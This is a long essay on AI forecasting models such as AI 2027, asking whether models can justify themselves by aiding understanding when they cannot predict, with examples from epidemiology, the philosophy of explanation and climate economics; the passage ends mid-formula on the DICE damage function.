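# Models for understanding and models for prediction in the debate over AI forecasts

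## The dispute and the terms it uses

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, how fast it will advance after that, and what the world will look like as it does. Some forecasters build models for this, and many of them concede that the dates their models produce may well be wrong. They think the models are still worth having because building or reading one teaches people how the parts of the problem fit together. Critics reply that nobody can check whether those lessons are correct, because nobody has yet seen AI transform the world.

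The understanding defence is the modellers' argument that a model can be valuable for the understanding it gives, even when it cannot predict specific outcomes. Writing down the assumptions shows which ones matter and what follows if one of them changes. People who refuse to build a model still rely on one in their heads, where nobody else can inspect it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives nearly the same reason for modelling, saying that a model lets forecasters weigh considerations "transparently and explicitly, as opposed to implicitly and all in our head".

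The critics raise the uncheckability objection. They grant that the defence works in fields where researchers can test a model by something other than its headline prediction, but deny that it carries over to an event that has never happened and that nobody can check before people have to act, because there a wrong model can leave its readers feeling as enlightened as a right one. The best-known target is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI overtakes humans within about two years. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a computational physicist who writes under that name, wants strong conceptual reasons for a model, or a good match with existing data, before anyone makes decisions based on it. titotal found neither in AI 2027.

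The two sides agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. titotal does not object to toy models (deliberately crude ones, for exploring an idea) as an intellectual exercise, and the AI Futures Project warns readers not to trust its model, or anyone else's, completely. They disagree about how much such a model should count in decisions such as whether to change careers or how to regulate an industry. They also disagree about data. Under *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, one commenter with more than a decade in technology forecasting took a view of modelling very different from a physicist's. The commenter argued that the value of such reports is usually not in believing the conclusion, and that tying a model more tightly to the available data can even do harm, compared with using a good set of clearly marked assumptions.

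### Models, parameters and distributions

Suppose a couple need another £30,000 for the deposit on a flat. They bring home £3,000 a month and spend £2,500, so they save £500 a month and will have the money in 60 months. This calculation is a model, meaning a simplified description, in equations, code or words, from which someone can work out consequences. It leaves out nearly everything that will happen to the couple in those five years, including interest, pay rises and boiler repairs. It is an explicit model because they have written it down. A vague sense that "we'll probably manage it by the time we're forty" is an implicit model, which also contains assumptions about income and spending.

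The £3,000 and the £2,500 are parameters, numbers someone has to supply before the model can give an answer. The couple can read the first off a payslip. The second is partly a guess about the future, and it matters a lot. If they spend £2,700, 8% more than they thought, they save £300 a month and wait 100 months. AI forecasts also mix measured and guessed parameters. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

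Suppose the couple don't know their future spending and think any figure from £2,300 to £2,800 is equally likely. They can pick one at random, work out the date, note it, and repeat this ten thousand times. The resulting dates form a probability distribution. The couple have the deposit within 46 months in a tenth of the runs (the 10th percentile), within 67 months in half of them (the median), and within 120 months in nine tenths (the 90th percentile). The later half of the dates is much more spread out than the earlier half, because dividing by a small monthly saving gives a very long wait. For the same reason, the most common dates (the mode) come well before the median.

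Forecasts of AI have this lopsided shape as well. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, gave a distribution for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI able to replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. The 10th percentile was mid-2027, the median mid-2032 and the 90th percentile 2085. In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Lifland explained the long tail partly by saying that computing power and research staff will grow more slowly in the 2030s, so if an Automated Coder has not arrived by then, the wait gets longer. The model's own median was late 2030, but Lifland moved it later by hand, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data.

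### What the forecasts are about

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. It is defined by its effect, so a very capable AI that nobody used would not count. Other forecasts concern "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The choice of target can affect a forecast more than anything else. The report cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour, which requires employers to have adopted the machines, was 2116. When comparing two forecasts, it helps to check that they concern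 the same event before looking for a deeper disagreement.

Much of the recent modelling starts from time horizons, a measure developed by the evaluation organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with an 80% horizon of one hour succeeds at four in five of the test tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the AI may need only minutes.

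In spring 2025 METR reported that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. To get a date from that trend, a forecaster must choose the horizon at which an AI would count as, for example, a superhuman coder. AI 2027 defines a superhuman coder as an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Lifland chose a horizon of ten years of human work, and a fellow forecaster on the project chose a month and a half. When titotal extended METR's trend, it reached Lifland's threshold in 2035 and the other in 2031. The four-year difference comes from the choice of threshold, which no measurement determines.

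A backcast runs a model backwards to check whether it reproduces what has already happened. The couple's budget implies they saved £6,000 last year. If their bank statements show £2,000, something in the budget is wrong, and they have learned this without waiting five years. titotal ran AI 2027's timeline model back to 2022 and found that it implied a much larger recent speed-up in AI research than one of the project's own forecasters believed had happened.

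A model that passes a backcast may still be wrong about the future, because the same data can fit several models that make different predictions. This problem is called underdetermination. For example, a year of slowly rising savings can fit both steady and accelerating growth. titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit METR's data, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. The predicted arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

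### Date, range, mechanism and story

A forecast may offer a date, a range, a mechanism or a story, and the couple could offer all four. Their date is five years from now, and their range is probably between four and ten years. Their mechanism is that the wait depends on the gap between income and spending, so it is very sensitive to small changes in either. In their story, the rent goes up in spring, one of them takes weekend shifts, and they get the keys just before Christmas. AI 2027 also has all four, and much of the argument over it comes from one person attacking the date while another defends the story.

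A date is useful in a forecast because it can eventually be checked, but its meaning can be unclear, since a single year can be a median, a mode or something else. When the writing of AI 2027 began, 2027 was lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median. By publication his median was 2028, though 2027 was still the mode. Other members of the team had later medians, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write the scenario, suggested reading it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". Forecasters also revise their dates, and according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

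A range conveys a forecaster's uncertainty more honestly than a single best estimate, but this also makes it harder to prove wrong. Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles are more than half a century apart, so few outcomes would count against them. The usual test is to collect many forecasts from the same source and check whether things given a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time, but as Sarma and colleagues point out, too few AI forecasts have resolved for that. Sometimes a forecaster gives only one end of a range, such as "probably no later than 2060". This is a bound, and it commits the forecaster to less than a best estimate would.

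A mechanism is an account of what drives what. The most important one in this debate is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. Someone can study that loop without forecasting any dates. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), for example, analyses it mathematically and concludes that growth that shoots to infinity at a finite date is harder to get than recent models borrowed from economics suggest. It also identifies the time each cycle of the loop takes as a neglected parameter. Such results are conditional conclusions, which have the form "if these assumptions hold, this follows" and don't establish whether the assumptions hold.

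Specific details make a story less likely to come true as a whole. Ten independent details that are each 80% likely all come true only about one time in nine. Lifland accepts this. The scenario's authors had to give their fictional AIs a definite goal, and Lifland recalls putting the one they picked at perhaps 10% or 20%. Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve the problem either. Lifland's example is a wild event with a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always writes the more likely month will never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about two in three. The authors say that working out the details tested their own thinking. They tried for some time to write an ending in which a longer pause gave people enough time to make AI safe, but could not find a version whose geopolitics they believed.

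These four things can succeed or fail separately. If an aunt dies and leaves the couple £15,000, they may reach their deposit on the predicted day even though their budget was wrong throughout. A budget that is right about everything except the level of spending may miss the date by years. The understanding defence is mainly about mechanisms and stories, and the passing of a date tests those least.

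Sarma and colleagues draw a related distinction. They think some inputs to AI forecasts, such as trends in computing power and investment, have real predictive value. They also think forecasting helps in the way contingency planning helps a defence ministry, which prepares for an invasion without first agreeing on its probability. But they complain that nobody has independently validated the models that now shape expectations, so both sides of the debate can quote Sarma and colleagues.

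### The dispute from 2008 to 2026

The argument is older than its application to AI. Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, told fellow builders of social simulations that people wrongly assume every model aims to predict, and listed sixteen other reasons to build one. The argument reached AI with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, which used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need, and put the median date around 2050. By 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky had attacked the whole method, and the blogger nostalgebraist had argued that the elaborate model rested on one or two assumptions. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, called such numbers "pseudo-quantification", while Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defended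 putting probabilities on unique events. The AI 2027 scenario was published in April 2025, and titotal's critique followed on 19 June. Lifland, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, replied within five hours. He conceded several mistakes, offered titotal a $500 bounty for finding them, and maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. In 2026 Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judged that the structure of Cotra's model had held up but that its date was about twenty years too late, chiefly because of one badly estimated parameter. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) traced how the AI 2027 forecasters' medians moved later during 2025 and how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's moved earlier again in early 2026. By the middle of that year the AI Futures Project put the real pace of progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's. The two sides still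 disagreed on the underlying question. In an interview released in August 2026, Lifland accepted some of titotal's objections to the forecast itself but rejected "basically all of the arguments around the value of this sort of exercise".

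## Explaining an event without being able to predict it

Epstein, whose sixteen reasons for modelling came up in the last section, used plate tectonics as his main example. The theory explains that earthquakes happen because the plates of the earth's crust push against one another, and strain builds up where they meet until the rock slips. Yet nobody can use it to predict the day a given city will shake. He added that electrostatics explains lightning, but we can't use it to predict where the next bolt will strike, and that evolution explains how species arise, although biologists cannot predict next year's flu strain. If these are good explanations, a model can explain something without predicting it.

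AI forecasters who stand by a model after its forecast date proves too early rely on the argument made for plate tectonics, that a theory can explain an event without predicting when it will happen. Whether this argument justifies keeping their model depends on what other evidence supports plate tectonics, and on what "predict" means.

Epstein set aside only crystal-ball prediction, though readers sometimes suppose he gave up more. He thought people might well be able to predict statistical regularities, such as the distribution of wealth or of epidemic sizes, and he wanted scientists to be able to name observations that would prove them wrong. One of his examples was a simulation that reconstructs the ancient Anasazi civilisation from the behaviour of simulated individuals. He considered it explanatory without insisting that it was predictive. That work drew heavily on data, though he did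 not think an explanation had to.

### The sixteen reasons

Epstein wrote his list off the top of his head and in no particular order. It is easier to assess in groups.

| Use of the model | Epstein's reasons | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Showing how something works | Explain; illuminate core dynamics; show that something simple is complex, or the reverse; test how robust a prevailing theory is; expose prevailing wisdom as incompatible with the data | The real thing works differently, or the data never conflicted with the received view |
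| Helping with a decision | Bound outcomes to a plausible range; illuminate core uncertainties; show trade-offs; offer options in a crisis | The outcome falls outside the range, or the recommended option makes things worse |
| Steering research | Guide data collection; suggest analogies; discover new questions | The new questions and data lead nowhere |
| Improving the people who use it | Promote a scientific habit of mind; train practitioners; discipline policy debate; educate the public | People reason no better than before, or learn something false |

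The nine reasons in the top two rows involve claims that could turn out false. If a modeller concludes that a disease will infect between 20% and 40% of a town and it infects 60%, the model has failed to bound the outcome, even though the modeller never named a date. A claim that a widely held opinion conflicts with the data is even easier to test, because the data already exist, like the bank statements of the couple saving for a flat.

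A modeller trying to "illuminate core uncertainties" can vary every parameter and find the one that changes the model's output most, but that finding holds only within the model. If the model leaves out whatever matters most in reality, the exercise leads people to measure the wrong thing.

The other seven reasons look less dependent on the model being right. Epstein called good simple models "fruitfully wrong", and a wrong model can prompt a good question. But his two examples of models guiding data collection were Maxwell's equations and general relativity. Physicists deduced from Maxwell's equations that radio waves exist, before anyone had found them, and from general relativity that gravity bends light. These are two of the most famous successful predictions in science, which makes them odd examples for a list of reasons other than prediction.

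He thought the most important benefit of modelling was the habit of mind it develops, which he described as a firm commitment to "I don't know". He explicitly credited this benefit to modelling in general rather than to any particular model. That is a decent reason for forecasters to write their assumptions down, but not a reason to believe AI 2027 over a rival forecast, since building the rival would have developed the same habit.

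### A threshold without a start date

One of the models Epstein praised as fruitfully wrong was the epidemic model that Kermack and McKendrick (1927) introduced in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*. It is a good test of his case because it is very simple and contains nothing about when an outbreak will begin.

The usual modern version divides a population into three fractions: those who can still catch the disease (S), those who have it (I), and those who have recovered and are immune (R). *Exploring Voluntary Vaccinating Behaviors using Evolutionary N-person Threshold Games* gives the equations in this form:

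dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β measures how often people have contacts close enough to pass on the disease, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover. In the middle equation, the infected group gains people at the rate βSI, as infected and susceptible people meet, and loses them at the rate γI, as they recover. The infected group therefore grows only while S is larger than γ/β.

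The ratio β/γ is called R0, the number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. The outbreak grows only while the susceptible fraction is above 1/R0, so it stops growing once the immune fraction reaches 1 − 1/R0. If R0 is 3, that threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 67%.

To see why, suppose 100 infected people would infect 300 others if nobody were immune. If two thirds of the people they meet are immune, they infect 100, and the number of cases holds steady. If half are immune, they infect 150, and the outbreak grows. If 80% are immune, they infect 60, who infect 36, and the outbreak dies away.

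A health ministry can learn a lot from this without knowing when the disease will arrive. It does not have to vaccinate everyone, but it should vaccinate a larger share of people against a more contagious disease. It also should not rely on infection to build immunity, because in an epidemic that starts with nobody immune, existing cases keep infecting others after the threshold is passed. With an R0 of three, these equations imply that about 94% of people eventually catch the disease.

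So far this supports Epstein, but the threshold is itself a prediction. If an outbreak with an R0 of three kept growing in an evenly mixed population that was 80% immune, the model would be wrong. Kermack and McKendrick also proved that if the number of susceptible people starts slightly above the threshold, the disease will infect about twice the excess. For a disease with an R0 of three in a town of 1,000, the threshold is 333 susceptible people. If the town starts with 353, about 40 should catch the disease before it fades. Researchers could check this against good records from enough such towns.

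The figure of 67% is much less certain than the existence of a threshold. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 with waning immunity in the UK population* puts the classic threshold for Covid-19 between 58% and 82%, because estimates of R0 ran from 2.4 to 5.6. The formula also assumes that everyone mixes evenly. A contested essay on lockdown policy, *COVID-19*, cites one model in which uneven mixing lowers the threshold from about 60% to 43% for an R0 of 2.5, and another that puts it at 10–25% for an R0 of 3. If immunity wears off, the infection may never die out. Public health officials still use the basic idea. For measles, *Can the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Variant Confer Natural Immunity against COVID-19?* gives a vaccination target of about 95%, which corresponds to an R0 of 20 in the simple formula.

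A ministry that treated 67% as a fact could be badly wrong in either direction. Epidemiologists can work out which refinements matter because outbreaks keep happening, and each one lets them compare the versions again.

### One argument, before or after the event

Epstein was disagreeing with a view that philosophers had argued over for sixty years. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. For example, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury dips before it rises. A physicist explains this by deducing the dip and the rise from the conditions (a glass tube, partly full of mercury, going into hot water) and some general laws. Glass and mercury both expand when they warm up, but mercury expands more, and the heat reaches the glass first.

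The same reasoning is an explanation if the physicist does it after watching the thermometer and a prediction if the physicist does it beforehand. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis. It implies that an explanation is incomplete if it could not have served as a prediction. Hempel and Oppenheim gave the example of a car that overturned "because" a tyre burst at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone, so the explanation is incomplete. By that standard, plate tectonics does not fully explain any particular earthquake, so Epstein cannot use it as a counterexample.

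In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the thesis. His best-known counterexample is paresis, a late form of syphilis that develops only in people whose earlier infection went untreated. Doctors explain a patient's paresis by the syphilis. But only about a quarter of people with untreated latent syphilis develop paresis, so a doctor should predict that any one of them will not.

Hempel answered that syphilis alone does not explain paresis, any more than buying a ticket explains winning a lottery. Something else must separate the quarter who develop paresis from the rest, and a full explanation would include it. Other philosophers concluded instead that a cause only has to raise the chance of its effect. This view seems closer to how doctors and most other people use the word "explain".

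However, Scriven's case supports an untested model less than it first appears to. The syphilis explanation cannot predict which patients will develop paresis, but it implies that nobody without syphilis will and that roughly one in four untreated patients will. Doctors can check both claims by counting cases, and people accept the explanation because its predictions about groups are correct.

Some good predictions explain nothing, which is another problem for the symmetry thesis. A falling barometer is a reliable sign of a storm but does not cause it. Troitzsch (2009), in *Not All Explanations Predict Satisfactorily, and Not All Good Predictions Explain*, points out that Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses very precisely with a wrong model.

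Economists also disagreed about what makes a model good. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that they should judge a model by its predictions and not worry much about whether its assumptions were realistic. He even said that important theories tend to have assumptions that are "wildly inaccurate" as descriptions. In one of his examples, someone might predict an expert billiards player's shots very well by assuming that the player works out the physics before each one, though no player does.

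Mäki, in *Rereading and rewriting F53 as a realist statement*, finds Friedman's essay so ambiguous and inconsistent that readers can draw several different positions from it. The popular reading still matters here because it conflicts with Epstein's defence. It has Friedman excusing crude assumptions if the predictions come true, whereas Epstein excuses a missing prediction if the model captures how the phenomenon works. A forecaster might quote Friedman when critics attack the assumptions and Epstein when they attack the dates. Either reply is respectable alone, but a forecaster who uses both leaves critics with nothing to test.

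### Earthquakes, lightning and flu again

Thompson and Derr (2009) replied to Epstein three months after his article appeared, in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*. They argued that each of the theories he cited explains only as much as it predicts. Geologists can use plate tectonics to predict roughly where earthquakes happen and to explain roughly why. They cannot use it to predict that a quake of a certain strength will hit a certain town on a certain day, or to explain why one did. Thompson and Derr added that seismologists would be overjoyed if they ever managed such predictions, mainly because a theory that predicts more precisely is a better theory.

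They seem to be right about Epstein's examples, even for a reader who rejects the symmetry thesis. Plate tectonics implies that earthquakes should cluster where plates meet, and they do. Seismologists already knew of many earthquake belts, though, so the speed of the plates is a better test. Geologists had worked out from magnetic stripes in the sea floor that the plates move a few centimetres a year, and when they later measured the movement directly by satellite, they found very similar speeds. If the plates had been standing still, it would not have mattered how much the theory seemed to illuminate.

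In the other two examples, scientists also had successful predictions to point to when they excused the theory for the one it could not make. Electrostatics cannot give the location of the next lightning bolt, but builders can use it to predict that a grounded metal rod on the roof is a likely place for it to strike. Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, lists several predictions biologists can make from evolution, including which fossils should turn up in rocks of a given age, how similar the genes of different species should be, and that nobody will find human remains alongside a *Tyrannosaurus*.

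Troitzsch complained that Thompson and Derr used "predict" so weakly that "earthquakes occur", a statement that requires no theory, would count as a prediction. He attributed most of the dispute to people using the word for answers to three different questions. In an epidemic in Leeds, for example, the first question is what kinds of outbreak are possible in a population like the city's at any given level of immunity. The second is whether the current outbreak will grow or fade, and the third is how many cases there will be on 1 March. On his account, a good explanation always answers the first question and sometimes the second, but it often cannot answer the third.

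Troitzsch also blamed failed earthquake forecasts largely on missing information. Seismologists don't know the exact shape, temperature and pressure of rock several kilometres down, and probably never will. An AI forecaster whose date was wrong can similarly say that the theory was sound but one of the inputs was bad. Alexander concluded roughly this about the biological anchors report. But seismologists can show that their theory is sound by pointing to plate speeds, and an AI forecaster who makes this defence needs comparable evidence.

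Douglas proposes a standard that fits these cases better than either strict symmetry or Epstein's slogan. Scientists must be able to draw some new, testable prediction from an explanation, but they need not have used it to predict the event it explains. The new prediction can concern the past, as long as the person making it doesn't yet know the answer, so a prediction about an undiscovered fossil counts. She thinks a successful prediction of this kind is stronger evidence than a fit to known facts, because a scientist cannot have adjusted the theory to match a result nobody had seen. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots gives a cause but fails the test, because either nothing further follows from it or what follows is plainly false.

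### A model with no confirmed predictions

Some models have no record of successful predictions, but a few of them are still useful. One example is the economist Thomas Schelling's famous model of segregated neighbourhoods. In the computer version that Thompson and Derr describe, red and green "turtles" live on a grid, and each moves if it is unhappy with the mix in the eight squares around it. The turtles end up in separate red and green areas even when all of them would prefer an integrated one. This happens because a few are isolated by chance and leave, which changes the mix for others.

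Schelling's model shows that segregation can arise without a desire to live apart, which many people had assumed was necessary. One counterexample is enough to refute that assumption, but it does not show that any real city became segregated this way. Rossiter, Noble and Bell (2010), in *Social Simulations*, accordingly treat Schelling's original work as an exploration of theory. A researcher who measured real residents' preferences and used the model to predict where they would end up living would be using it differently, and would have to compare the results with an actual city.

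Thompson and Derr still thought the model was predictive. They inferred that integrated neighbourhoods should contain intolerant people trying to leave, and segregated ones should contain tolerant people who are embarrassed to live there, but not enough to move. They suspected that sociologists would confirm this, but cited nobody who had. They therefore admired the model and considered it useful even though its prediction was untested.

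A model of AI research can be useful in the same limited way. If someone insists that progress must slow down as ideas get harder to find, a modeller can produce a consistent set of assumptions under which it speeds up. This shows that slower progress doesn't necessarily follow, but not whether the assumptions describe any real laboratory. *The explanatory potential of artificial societies* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2009) reaches a related conclusion about simulated societies. It argues that if they add to understanding, they do so by offering a possible account of how a system's parts could work together to produce a result, which differs considerably from a possible history of what caused it.

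An untested model can therefore serve perhaps half of the purposes on Epstein's list. It can still help people raise questions, decide what data to collect, argue more rigorously, and show that a theory is less robust than its supporters believed. People cannot yet trust it to explain what will happen, give a range of likely outcomes, or identify the policy with the better trade-off, because all of those uses depend on the model resembling the world.

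Cleland argues in *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science* that researchers who study particular past events often accept a hypothesis without any successful prediction, and rarely reject one because a prediction failed. The predictions are usually too vague to settle much. Forecasters might argue that if geologists and palaeontologists work this way, it is unfair to demand more of people who study AI. But researchers who study the past can compare rival explanations against the traces an event left, such as the crater and layer of debris from the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, while forecasters have no such traces of events that haven't happened yet.

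A more promising way to justify trust in a model is to point to its record on similar cases. When a new virus appears, the epidemic model has no confirmed predictions about that virus, but epidemiologists reasonably give it some trust because they have used it on other diseases. Models of AI research also rely on earlier work, mostly by economists studying how human researchers produce growth. How much trust that work justifies depends on whether research done by AIs responds to money, computing power and harder problems in the way that human research has. People who accept every equation in the model can still disagree about that.

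## How the purpose of a model sets the test it must pass

A forester who wants to know how much timber a wood will yield needs a model of how fast the trees grow. An ecologist who wants to know how many species the same wood can support needs a different model, so it makes little sense to ask which is the better model of the wood. *Different Modelling Purposes* (2019), by Bruce Edmonds and other social simulators, uses a similar comparison to argue that people should judge a model as a tool, by how well it serves its maker's stated purpose. Epstein had listed sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model. The 2019 paper settles on seven purposes and explains how a model can fail at each.

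| Purpose | What the modeller has to show | What would show that the model had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The model reliably anticipates data nobody has seen yet, accurately enough to be useful | New data arrive and don't match, or nobody can tell when to rely on it |
| Explanation | Plausible mechanisms, run forward, produce the observed outcome | The mechanisms don't operate in reality, or the match vanishes after a small change in the settings |
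| Description | The model captures what matters about one particular case | Its parts don't trace back to evidence about that case |
| Theoretical exploration | Certain assumptions generally lead to a certain result | A bug produced the result, or it holds only in a few special settings |
| Illustration | One clear example of an idea | The example is confusing, or doesn't behave as the idea requires |
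| Analogy | A useful way of thinking about something | It suggests nothing worth following up |
| Social learning | A group reaches a shared view, or at least sees where its members differ | People don't engage, or the most powerful member's view simply wins |

Only models meant for prediction, explanation or description are judged against observed evidence. A model can succeed at any of the other four purposes and still be wrong about the world.

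Prediction has the strictest test because it leaves modellers the least room to fool themselves. Economists often fit a model to part of their data and check it against the rest. The group considers even this too weak, since a modeller whose model fails can adjust it and try again. They cite a 1983 study in which, by their account, 37 of 40 economic models failed on newly available data. They don't count a backcast as a prediction either, because the forecaster already knows how the past turned out.

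Their example of explanation is a simulation of water sharing in Bali, where farmers make agreements about water and temples enforce them. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing and a colleague used it to compare the real system with alternatives and identify its advantages. It doesn't predict that farmers elsewhere would invent the same system. It also gives only one possible causal chain, and another might fit the facts just as well. The group therefore advises modellers to reproduce several different patterns at once, which is much harder to do by accident than reproducing one.

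Theoretical exploration produces conditional conclusions, so modellers must check the code and logic carefully but need no data. The group classes Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods as an illustration, because he needed only one clear counterexample. Their example of an analogy is Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which matched simple strategies for deciding, round after round, whether to cooperate. Axelrod applied the results to many things, including unofficial truces between First World War trenches, without specifying how the model related to any measurement. The group warns that an analogy seems very general because people adjust the comparison for each new case, usually without noticing.

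In northern Thailand, cattle herders and forest officials helped design a simulation of the land they were fighting over. Some of the people involved had at first refused to meet the herders, and by the end the two sides were planning a joint field experiment on pasture. The project succeeded as social learning, but this didn't show that the simulation was right about how grass grows.

### A separate justification for each purpose

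The group's central rule is that a modeller who claims a second purpose for a model must justify the model again for that purpose. For example, some farmers in the Cévennes, in southern France, played a role-playing game about pine trees spreading into their pastures. They liked it enough to ask for the model behind it so they could plan real work on their land. The researchers built a new version with finer spatial detail, because the original was only meant to support the game.

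A model that explains the last ten years well can forecast the next ten badly, because a modeller who adjusts it until it reproduces the past may have fitted accidents that won't recur. Assuming that a model that explains well will also predict well is probably the most tempting shortcut.

In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Parker (2020) makes the idea more exact by calling a model adequate for a purpose if people who use it in a given way, in given circumstances, are very likely to achieve that purpose. The same model can therefore be adequate for one group of users and inadequate for another. One of her examples is a set of equations that are very accurate but so complicated that users can't see what explains the result. Climate scientists already work partly in this way. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some models less weight, or none, when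 estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

Sometimes people can test directly whether a model is adequate for its purpose. A wind farm operator can compare a model's forecasts of power output with the actual output. Testing a model of a nuclear accident this way would be dangerous, so engineers might instead check whether it correctly simulates how other materials spread in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, a good result only weakly supports using the model for that reactor.

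Parker also insists that evaluators settle what would count as success before they start. One of her examples is a model meant to improve Illinois high school students' knowledge of world geography. Its purpose is a kind of understanding, which a teacher could test with an exam.

A forecaster who says a model is for understanding should be able to state what it is meant to teach and to whom. Suppose the forecaster claims readers will learn that AI progress depends more on computing power than on the number of researchers. Others can then check whether readers came away believing this and whether it is true. Without a stated lesson and an intended reader, they can check neither, so the model cannot fail.

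Adequacy for purpose is harder to judge when a model's makers don't know who will use it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that adequacy for purpose can be a poor tool for evaluation when the people who generate data are separate from the people who use them. A forecast on a public website probably has a similar problem, because its makers may have written it for other forecasters but can't stop a minister from reading it as a prediction.

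### Switching purposes

Critics who raise the uncheckability objection often suspect forecasters of presenting a model as a forecast and then, when it is attacked, calling it an aid to thought. By then, readers may have changed their plans because of the predicted date. The forecasters also offer no test for the new purpose, so the model is judged neither as a forecast nor as an aid to thought. The charge matters for AI 2027, which had a year in its title and which its writers also defended as an exercise.

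It isn't always easy to tell whether a model's makers or its readers switched its purpose. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book commissioned by the Club of Rome, used a computer model to show how population and industry might collapse as resources ran down. Many readers took it as a prediction. The book said its graphs were not exact predictions, but also that the model was already developed enough to be "of some use to decision-makers", without making clear what use. The Edmonds group regards the model as an illustration that readers misread, but thinks the book encouraged this by writing about the model's variables as if they were the things they represented.

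Retreating to a more modest purpose for a model can be honest, but there must still be evidence that the model serves that purpose. If nobody can show that a climate model predicts warming to within a given margin, Parker suggests asking whether there is evidence that it can do something easier, such as revealing what is possible. A forecaster who retreats in this way should also openly withdraw the predicted date and stop using it to tell people how urgently they should act.

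One model can also serve two purposes without harm, if its makers are open about both and test it for both. The couple saving for a flat might use their budget both to tell their landlord when they'll move out and to decide whether cutting their spending is worth the trouble. They can test the first use by comparing their savings with the forecast each month. To test the second, they can spend £200 less one month and see whether they save £200 more. If the boiler then breaks and they miss their date, they still have good reason to trust what they learned from the budget about spending.

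Parker discusses a real model that comes close to this. Researchers in the Netherlands wanted to compare flood and water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100 and to explore the options with the people affected. The model therefore had to be accurate enough to rank policies, and fast and transparent enough for those discussions. The researchers checked both requirements. For accuracy, they tested whether the model put past lake levels on the right side of the thresholds at which serious damage begins, and whether experts found its responses to changes such as altered dikes plausible. These tests could not directly confirm a ranking for 2100.

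### Insights, not numbers

The closest precedent for the argument over AI forecasts comes from economists who model energy and climate. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, American officials increasingly relied on large computer models of energy markets. The Energy Modeling Forum, founded at Stanford University in 1976, brought those officials together with the people who built the models. *Modeling for insights, not numbers* (Huntington, Weyant and Sweeney, 1982) described the forum's work, and its title became the best-known slogan for defending models as aids to understanding. The paper reported a common view that policy models should mainly provide insights rather than "precise-looking projections", and that a preoccupation with detailed numbers had reduced the models' influence on important decisions.

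A working group at the forum would choose a topic, run several existing models on the same test cases and publish a comparison of their strengths and weaknesses. In the forum's first study, the group examined how much the economy would shrink if energy became scarce. Huntington (2021) recalls in *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights* that the group could explain much of the answer with a simple curve, because the answer depended so heavily on how easily businesses could replace energy with other things. After discussing the evidence with other analysts, some government participants changed their own estimates of how strongly energy demand responds to price.

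This was a good way to find out whether people understood the models, but a worse way to find out whether they understood energy, since every model might share the same mistake. Issues in Science and Technology's *Improving Prediction of Energy Futures* describes a mistake that energy modellers made. Energy turned out cheaper than they had expected, which should have led people to use more of it, but consumption stayed low because the modellers had underestimated how much more efficiently Americans could use energy. An insight about how price affects demand can therefore also mislead people if it leaves out another important factor.

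### The functions Pindyck attacked

Climate economists later built integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the economy with a model of the climate. William Nordhaus built one of the first, which became known as DICE. Emissions from economic activity warm the planet, and warming affects the economy, so Nordhaus (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, argues for analysing the economy and the climate together. Economists use these models to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, concludes that economists can learn "very little" about policy from the models.

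His main target was the damage function, which turns a rise in temperature into a loss of income. In DICE it has this form:

L(T) = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

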